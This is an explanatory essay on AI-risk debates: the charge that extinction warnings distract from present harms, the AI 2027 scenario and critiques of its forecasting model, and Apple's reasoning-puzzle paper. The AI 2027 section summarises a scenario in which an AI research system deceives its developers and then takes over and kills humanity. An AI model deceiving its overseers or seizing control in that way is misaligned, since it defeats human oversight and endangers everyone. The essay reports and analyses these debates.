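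Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, whether deliberate or not, but does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It also lists fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content, and calls all of these "critically important", but its joint agenda covers only frontier AI.

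The summit had practical results too. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had set up the world's first AI Safety Institute to test models, and that Bengio would lead an international report on the science. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten governments and the European Union, but not China, recognised the importance of working with the companies that build the models. Meta was among those companies, although its leaders had not signed the May statement.

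### Starting from documented harms

Bender and Alex Hanna answered the statement in August 2023 with a Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which the magazine printed the following February as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They begin with existing harms: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They then argue that much of the evidence behind the warnings comes from companies or company-funded academics, and that outsiders cannot reproduce it. They single out a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's claim that its models solve problems absent from their training data, which nobody could check because OpenAI would not disclose the data. They conclude that lawmakers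 should rely on independent scholarship, including social science, about harms that have already happened. In another essay that month, quoted on the website for their book, The AI Con, they propose using these "identified harms" to fill gaps in existing law.

Focusing on documented harm is in many ways good advice for a regulator. A wrongful arrest caused by software has a date, a victim and a police force that can stop using the software, and nobody has to settle what intelligence is before acting. But a regulator who waits for documented harm cannot prepare for a kind of accident that has not happened yet. Hendrycks's example was pandemics, which few people thought about before COVID-19.

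The essay's claims about the technology have held up badly. Bender and Hanna wrote that language models have no ability to reason and compared them to "enormous Magic 8 Balls". Their objection to OpenAI's secrecy was fair, but a claim that outsiders cannot check may still be true. The OpenAI model that settled an open conjecture in geometry in 2026 could not have found the answer in its training data, because nobody had solved it before. This weakens the case for ignoring warnings on the ground that the powerful machines are a "fantasy", though not the case for dealing with wrongful arrests.

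### What the distraction charge would have to mean

The charge, stated so that it can be tested, is that present harms would have received more attention in 2023 if extinction had received less. Even if the news covered extinction and neglected bias, that wouldn't establish the charge, because bias might have received even less attention without the boom in AI news.

Whether the warnings distract also depends on whose attention is meant. The public can worry about two things at once, and a frightening story about AI may make people more suspicious of AI generally. Newspaper space is limited, but an article on extinction may displace one on football instead of one on facial recognition. Foundations have fixed budgets, though the money for work on bias and the money for work on extinction often come from different foundations. Lawmakers probably have the least attention to spare, because a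 committee can hold only so many hearings and a summit only so many sessions. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is one of the few critical essays to propose a mechanism for the distraction. It argues that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, but concedes that talk of rogue machines also draws policymakers towards AI safety.

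In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the distraction charge as a formal argument. Its first premise is that extinction talk increases hype and investment, and leads executives to dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, companies to steer discussion towards the future, and politicians to write laws for future systems. The second premise is that these effects distract from real harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They thought ChatGPT's success explained the investment better than extinction talk did. Against the claim about politicians, they noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They judged the argument "largely unsupported", but allowed that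 some distraction was possible.

Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers can check the paper's reasoning without trusting him, and some of it is too favorable to his side. Newsom's veto shows that he did not put catastrophic risk first, but legislators still had to spend time debating and passing the bill before he could veto it.

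### A test on the public

The best direct test of the distraction charge measures public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered all 69 of their hypotheses in advance.

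Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. The second study left out the capability question because Hoes and Gilardi had realised that it mixed likelihood with impact. The third study used all three measures.

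The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values under 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
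| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Nearly all ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, though only one rise, in the first study, was clear. If the headlines had distracted people, those ratings should have fallen. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

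The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which only just missed significance, and someone defending the distraction charge would start there. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Its figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 among those participants is unlikely. Half of the second study's sample was British, however, and participants in that study rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the third rated them all. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on immediate harms mixed and write that they find no consistent sign of distraction, a more careful conclusion than the one in their title.

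The measures also have limits. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms and of benefits, which raises doubts about how they understood the question. A rating scale also lets people give everything a ten, while a ranking would force them to choose. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in the first two studies, but their article bases its test on the ratings. And reading five headlines once is very different from months of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

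Narayanan responded to the paper by publicly admitting that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He wrote that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier and had said so in talks and podcasts. He added that the charge had not held up for advocacy and policy either. Since President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, he wrote, the people worried about safety and the people worried about ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

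### Newsrooms, foundations and lawmakers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, treats the Zurich result as evidence against the claim that the warnings distract individuals, but leaves open whether they divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey experiment cannot show which stories editors cut or which bills committees drop. The evidence on these wider effects is observational, so it can show what happened alongside the warnings but not what would have happened without them.

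News coverage gives the charge little support. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Harms to society were the largest category, and existential risks made up at most 9% in any region. The sample has gaps, because paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading most of the articles they had identified. Still, it seems unlikely that a topic with so small a share of the coverage crowded out other harms.

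*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Pieces about short-term risks increased more than pieces about long-term ones, even though Tegmark is Swedish and the national media sometimes consult him. The study covered only 74 articles, so this is weak evidence at most. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the language of warning became up to three times as common in articles about AI after ChatGPT's release, but writers also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which. That should bother both camps, because such warnings tell readers little, whether the writer had extinction or biased software in mind.

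Swoboda and colleagues take part of their evidence on money and policy from a late-2023 post on a forum for effective altruists, a movement that has put much money and effort into reducing extinction risk. The post's author worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp. The grants listed in the post went up after the warnings. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, after $570,000 over five. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings.

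The same author looked at Google searches and found that interest in most critics and present harms had held steady or grown. Copyright was a possible exception. After allowing for overall interest in AI, searches for copyright tended to be lower when searches for extinction risk were higher, while searches for Bender tended to be higher. The result for Bender makes sense, because reporters who covered the pause letter also wanted to hear from its critics.

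The best evidence for the charge comes from policy. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government said that present harms were better handled through national law and existing international talks. That division is defensible, but ministers and chief executives still spent most of those sessions on speculative risks. A House of Lords committee later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Biden's executive order, issued two days before the summit, is evidence against the charge. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as advanced models, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League,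 called it "quite comprehensive".

Some critics still make the charge, often in forms that the Zurich experiments don't address. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the extinction thesis an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power in a few companies, and Hoes and Gilardi report no result on that subject. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the charge about lawmakers. He argues that before 2023 officials in Brussels and Washington used "AI risks" to mean proven problems such as discrimination. Then von der Leyen adopted the language of extinction, praised the companies' voluntary rules in the same speech and, a few months later, pushed to water down the EU's AI Act. A politician's actions are at least the right kind of evidence, but he shows only a sequence of events. He doesn't show that fear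 of extinction caused the last step, which ordinary lobbying could have caused.

People who fear extinction have the opposite complaint. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay that urges more advocacy, objects that policymakers "are still worried about the wrong risks". It also reports that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. Civil society includes campaigners against both extinction and bias, so the figure suggests that the two camps may have focused on each other when industry was the bigger rival.

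## The AI 2027 scenario: ridicule, detailed critique and joint statements

The extinction statement of 2023 was one sentence long and gave no date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI surpasses human beings by the end of 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly all of them. A small group called the AI Futures Project put it online on 3 April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Some critics laughed at it and others checked its mathematics. Two critics with a rival account of AI's future later wrote a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team.

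### The story and its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. He left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In a forecast written more than a year before ChatGPT, he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record in competitions, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the group's material as a story.

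In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain sells clumsy AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, in mid-2025. By early 2026 its agents make its progress on algorithms 50% faster. China pools its companies' AI research that summer and steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. In March OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. By September a successor does AI research better than any person, and staff find signs that it is deceiving them. A committee must then decide whether to slow down. AI takes over and wipes out humanity in 2030 if the committee presses on, while a handful of people stay in control if it slows down.

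Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that dismissing talk of superintelligence as hype was tempting but "would be a grave mistake". They also avoided the vagueness that critics fault in much AI hype. In an interview on episode 50 of AXRP (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but that a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely.

However, the title "AI 2027" was easy to misread as the authors' median forecast. When Kokotajlo started writing, the story's dates did match his median, meaning he thought events were as likely to come sooner as later. By publication, all the authors had medians later than 2027. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been the most likely single year, not the median.

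JD Vance, the American vice president, is the scenario's best-known political reader. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it, though *On different worldviews*, an essay comparing the scenario with its main rival, mentions only that he had "reportedly" done so. In the same interview, Vance doubted that America could risk pausing if China did not.

An appendix sets out the model used to forecast the date of the superhuman coder. The model relies on measurements by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. This is the system's 80% time horizon. It was about 15 minutes in early 2025 and had been growing exponentially. The forecasters extended the trend to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland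 chose ten years of human work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They then allowed for AI speeding up its own development. They preferred a second, more elaborate method, but it reused much of the first.

### Ridicule

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna discussed the scenario on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, within weeks of its publication. They named the podcast after an American television show whose characters heckle bad films, and they similarly read writing about AI aloud, stopping to jeer. They call this "ridicule as praxis", meaning ridicule as a way of putting theory into action. Their book The AI Con, published in May 2025, recommends both ridicule and asking plain questions about what a system is for and who benefits from it.

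The hosts defend ridicule partly with the familiar argument that a serious rebuttal lends status to its target. A forecast like AI 2027 already gets much of its persuasive force from its graphs, appendices and expert reviewers, and laughter doesn't add to its standing. Laughter also lets listeners without technical training feel entitled to their doubts. It relieves the tedium of answering one extreme claim after another, and the hosts promise their audience catharsis.

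But Bender and Hanna could not deny AI 2027 status, because it already had a huge audience and a reader in the White House. Laughing at it was no more likely to make it go away than refusing to discuss LaMDA had been in 2022. Mockery also does little for undecided readers. Someone who has just learned that Kokotajlo foresaw the chip controls wants to know which step of his new forecast fails, and from a joke they learn only that clever people find it silly. A joke also works just as well against a true claim. In 1920 the New York Times mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking a rocket could work in a vacuum, and it printed a correction in July 1969, when Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

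Ridicule isn't especially quick, at least as Bender and Hanna practise it, because they read their targets closely, including the footnotes. Their first target, a long essay by a Google vice president, took them three episodes in 2022. AI 2027 credits two outsiders with corrections, both of whom examined the model.

### Checking the model

One of the two was titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong and elsewhere. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), he writes that he had been happy to dismiss the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading and he saw people base life decisions on it. So in June 2025, in his spare time, he criticised the timeline model in detail, which is only one of the scenario's appendices. His article was almost as long as the write-up he was criticising, and he apologised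 for its length.

One of his objections uses only school mathematics and concerns the "superexponential" curve, to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% probability. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting length. For 2030, titotal's formula gave a horizon containing the square root of a negative number.

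The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach each forecaster's threshold, without allowing for AI speeding up research. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
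| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

On the steeper curve, an AI that could barely do anything would reach Jurkovic's threshold only 16 months after one that could already do 15-minute tasks. A Reddit user had tried a starting point of 15 nanoseconds in the forecasters' simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026.

The AI Futures Project replied at length around the end of the year in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This makes the model coherent. On the project's version of the curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. But the reply doesn't justify the assumption that each doubling takes 10%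 less time than the last, which the original model treated as certain. The result depends heavily on that figure. If each doubling were 5% shorter instead, the limit would be 90 months, not 45.

METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two different curves to them about equally well, so past data could not settle the matter. One curve gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

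AI 2027 therefore relied on a conceptual argument. If an AI beats human experts at tasks of every length, no task is too long for it, so its horizon is infinite and the curve must become vertical at some point. This is sound if the horizon measures only how long people take to do a task, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to steepen. Lifland's intuition was that the steepening would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he conceded that the formula was probably too aggressive for short tasks.

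In his critique, titotal also found a plain error. When he ran the model backwards, its results implied that AI research in 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had put the help from AI tools at 3% to 30%. The authors traced this to a bug. A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared to compare new AI systems with the scenario also did not come from the model. Lifland confirmed that it was only "meant to give a rough sense". But titotal wrongly accused the team of leaving an important parameter out of its write-up, then found it in a table and apologised.

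The authors paid titotal $500. Fixing the bug alone made the model's median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. That fix, corrections from a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own moved the median in the simpler method, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. On the day the critique appeared, Lifland commented that it would not move the group's overall median significantly. He later edited the comment to say that it might.

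So the critique changed the forecast considerably, but probably few of the scenario's readers heard about it, since they had seen a vivid story and the correction was a long article about curve-fitting. The critique's tone may not have helped. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a mostly grateful response, objected that titotal could have left the word "bad" out of his title and still made his disagreement clear.

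A deeper disagreement remained about whether anyone should publish such a model. Titotal refused to offer his own, and advised people to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that everybody bets on AI's future anyway, and that a flawed estimate is better than an unexamined one. A student who pays for law school, for example, is implicitly assuming that AI will not do most legal work soon. Both positions are reasonable, and they are more compatible than the exchange suggests. As the AI 2027 team pointed out, a plan that survives extreme uncertainty also has to work if advanced AI arrives early. But the model's median moved by more than two years when two volunteers inspected it, so it can support only the claim that 2027 was possible.

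### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who had criticized the pause letter in 2023, published a long essay called "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as AI 2027. Readers soon treated it as the main alternative to AI 2027, though they had not written it as a reply. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they argue that AI will also transform society, but over decades.

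Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the slow process of people and institutions learning to use those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. American factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to rebuild the factories around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes are serious. Their example is a widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. As AI improves, they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising it. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to absorb many kinds of shock, rather than restrict AI to a few trusted companies.

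Unlike ridicule and error-hunting, a rival account helps undecided readers by telling them what to expect instead. Its predictions can also be tested like anyone else's, and some evidence already goes against them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Programmers evidently did not need decades to adopt AI. But code is unusually easy to test and correct, so hospitals and courts may still follow the slower pattern.

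The essay required far more work from its authors than a rebuttal would have. They renamed their newsletter, formerly AI Snake Oil, and began turning the essay into a book for 2027. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes this as a shift away from writing about AI's present and near-term effects. In 2023 the two critics had complained that speculation about the future diverted resources from present problems. Now they were spending their own time on the future, because they could not displace an existing picture of it without offering an alternative.

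In the guide, they also say they think a middle ground between the two accounts is hard to find, because the accounts differ over how technology changes society as well as over dates, and someone committed to one worldview has trouble understanding the other.

### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen representing AI 2027. The two sides had already held a live debate, but it was too short for them to work out fully why they disagreed.

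Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", and that if strong AGI came soon, it would not be normal. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that most existing benchmarks would probably be solved by 2028, but that high scores would not mean AI could do the corresponding jobs. They thought AI might keep failing at routine tasks through at least 2029. They also agreed that nobody had solved how to align AI with human intentions, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more open. They wrote that governments should watch for AI rapidly improving itself in secret inside a company.

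The article took seven months to appear and changed neither side's forecast, but it gave lawmakers a list of measures they could adopt without first deciding who was right about superintelligence. It also narrowed the dispute to a fairly specific question, whether AI that automates AI research would set off a rapid acceleration. Each side gave up some distinctiveness, since Kokotajlo's group signed a statement that strong AGI might not arrive in the 2020s, and Narayanan and Kapoor signed a warning about an intelligence explosion.

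A similar meeting took place a year later, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a sceptical researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected. Erdil put the chance of AI outclassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Both thought even 20% was high enough to require a serious plan.

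### The record up to December 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so they had an obvious temptation to grade it generously. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They rejected a different way of averaging, which would have given 75% or 84%, because it put too much weight on forecasts of computing power. The AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90% in August 2026. An outsider's review from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable and found events only about a month behind the scenario, but it covered only the earliest and easiest predictions.

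| In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|
| An AI scores 85% on a standard test of fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI was earning about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| Rivals are 3–9 months behind the leader in late 2025 | The gap was at most about 2 months |
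| AI takes over much coding work in early 2026 | The authors judge this "very on-point" |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| Chinese models are about 6 months behind | About 7 months |
| The leading company can keep out major criminal hackers | Anthropic and OpenAI could not |

AI 2027 made some correct predictions, but they don't all count equally. Its authors admit that several of its descriptions of how companies train and test AI were already true when it appeared. The plot depends most on how much AI speeds up software research, and the scenario's forecast of that for 2025 was clearly wrong. Its authors' estimate of the speedup at the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning.

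Their timelines lengthened and then shortened. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, after a run of impressive coding agents, their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The largest revision came in November. METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Kokotajlo's group calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance. All of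 them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the joint article, which three of the scenario's authors had signed a year earlier.

Much now depends on one study that outsiders cannot fully check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At the low end of that range, AI's share would be a speed-up of only about 1.2. Still, METR had access that no earlier critic or forecaster had, and its finding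 is much better evidence than the curve that titotal critiqued in detail.

The original model's errors were still real, and an early arrival would not make a 15-minute horizon and an arbitrary 10% good grounds for predicting one. But the critics who expected the scenario to look ridiculous by now were also wrong. By late 2026 events were somewhat behind its schedule on most measures, and perhaps ahead on the one that drives the plot. Its boldest claims, that superhuman researchers will deceive their makers and then take over, concern 2027 and later, and nobody has been able to test them yet.

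## Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper and the rebuttals that followed

*AI 2027* assumed that language models would soon do research better than people. In June 2025, two months after that scenario appeared, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which many readers took as proof that such models could not reason at all. The paper tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. On puzzles above a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero.

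### The experiment

Developers usually measure reasoning with mathematics problems, but a model may have met the same problems in training. Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they could add one piece at a time and leave the rules unchanged. They used four:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
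- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding and jumping forwards only.
- River Crossing: ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers mainly compared models with and without reasoning. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ways, and compared R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with V3, its ordinary counterpart. They also ran some tests on OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens (words or word fragments). A program checked the list of moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

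On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

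The researchers gave the models a solution procedure for two of the puzzles and were most surprised that the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. This suggested that the models could not even follow instructions. That is a fair reading for Tower of Hanoi. But the procedure for Checker Jumping, printed in the paper's appendix, only tells the model to try every legal move and back up when it gets stuck. A model following it would still have to search for the solution, so that half of the experiment shows little about following instructions.

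### Marcus's "knockout blow"

Apple released the paper just before its annual developers' conference, and it spread quickly on X. VentureBeat quoted the maker of an AI tool for writing LinkedIn posts, who said Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models only memorise patterns.

Gary Marcus, who had told the Senate in 2023 that AGI was not close, gave the paper its largest audience with his essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. He reported in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that more than 150,000 people had read the essay, and the Guardian published an adaptation. Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" and thought it confirmed what he had argued since 1998, that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and break down on others. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957, and a billion-dollar system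 could not. Although the headline was a question, Marcus wrote in the essay that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI were "truly remote", and that anybody who saw LLMs as a direct route to an AGI that could transform society for the good was "kidding themselves".

Marcus admitted one weakness in the argument, which is that many people also make mistakes on Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He answered that AGI ought to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. By that definition, failing at the puzzle does count against a model. It counts much less if AGI means doing most intellectual work as well as people can, because a person who needed a thousand error-free moves would write a program.

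Shojaee and colleagues conceded in their limitations section that puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", but their title is much broader.

### What the output limit explains

To move a tower of N disks, a player moves the top N − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, 8 take 255 and 15 take 32,767.

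An early critic on X, who posts as Lisan al Gaib, objected that every model must fail above 13 disks because it cannot write out that many moves. Lawsen (2025) estimated in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that each move takes about 10 tokens, which makes the objection easy to check. The last column of the table gives the chance of a perfect run for a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

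| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of the 64,000 limit | Perfect runs at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | practically none |

The objection is correct for 13 or more disks, where Apple marked models wrong for not writing answers that could not fit within the token limit. But the models were already failing at about 8 disks, where the answer takes up 4% of the limit and leaves over 61,000 tokens for reasoning. Marcus made this point within days.

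### What a small error rate explains

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly about 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% with 10, and 2% with 12. Its scores would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. A steep fall in the score therefore doesn't have to mean that the model suddenly lost the ability to reason.

Some researchers still read a steep fall that way. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) proposed that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse. Yet for Tower of Hanoi they give the same formula behind the table's last column, per-move accuracy raised to the number of moves, and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. By that formula, a model that reasons well but makes occasional mistakes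 would fail their test.

Apple's figures fit the formula better for DeepSeek-R1 than for Claude. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so a constant error rate would make the score at each size roughly the square of the score at the size below. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% at 8 disks, so its failure at 9 is close to the predicted score of about 3%, or less than one success in 25 attempts. Marcus read Claude's score off Apple's graph as under 80% at 7 disks and almost nothing at 8. If the first figure was close to 80%, the second should have been around 60%.

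Claude also made its first mistake sooner on the larger puzzle, getting through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failing before the 50th with 12. With a constant error rate, adding disks would not make the first mistake come sooner, so Claude must have done worse on each move when the puzzle was larger. Later work on long tasks supports treating the simple formula as only a starting point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models' accuracy per step is not constant over a long run, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, calls independent errors "a useful null model" rather than a confirmed law. It reports that in practice long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that nobody can yet predict which.

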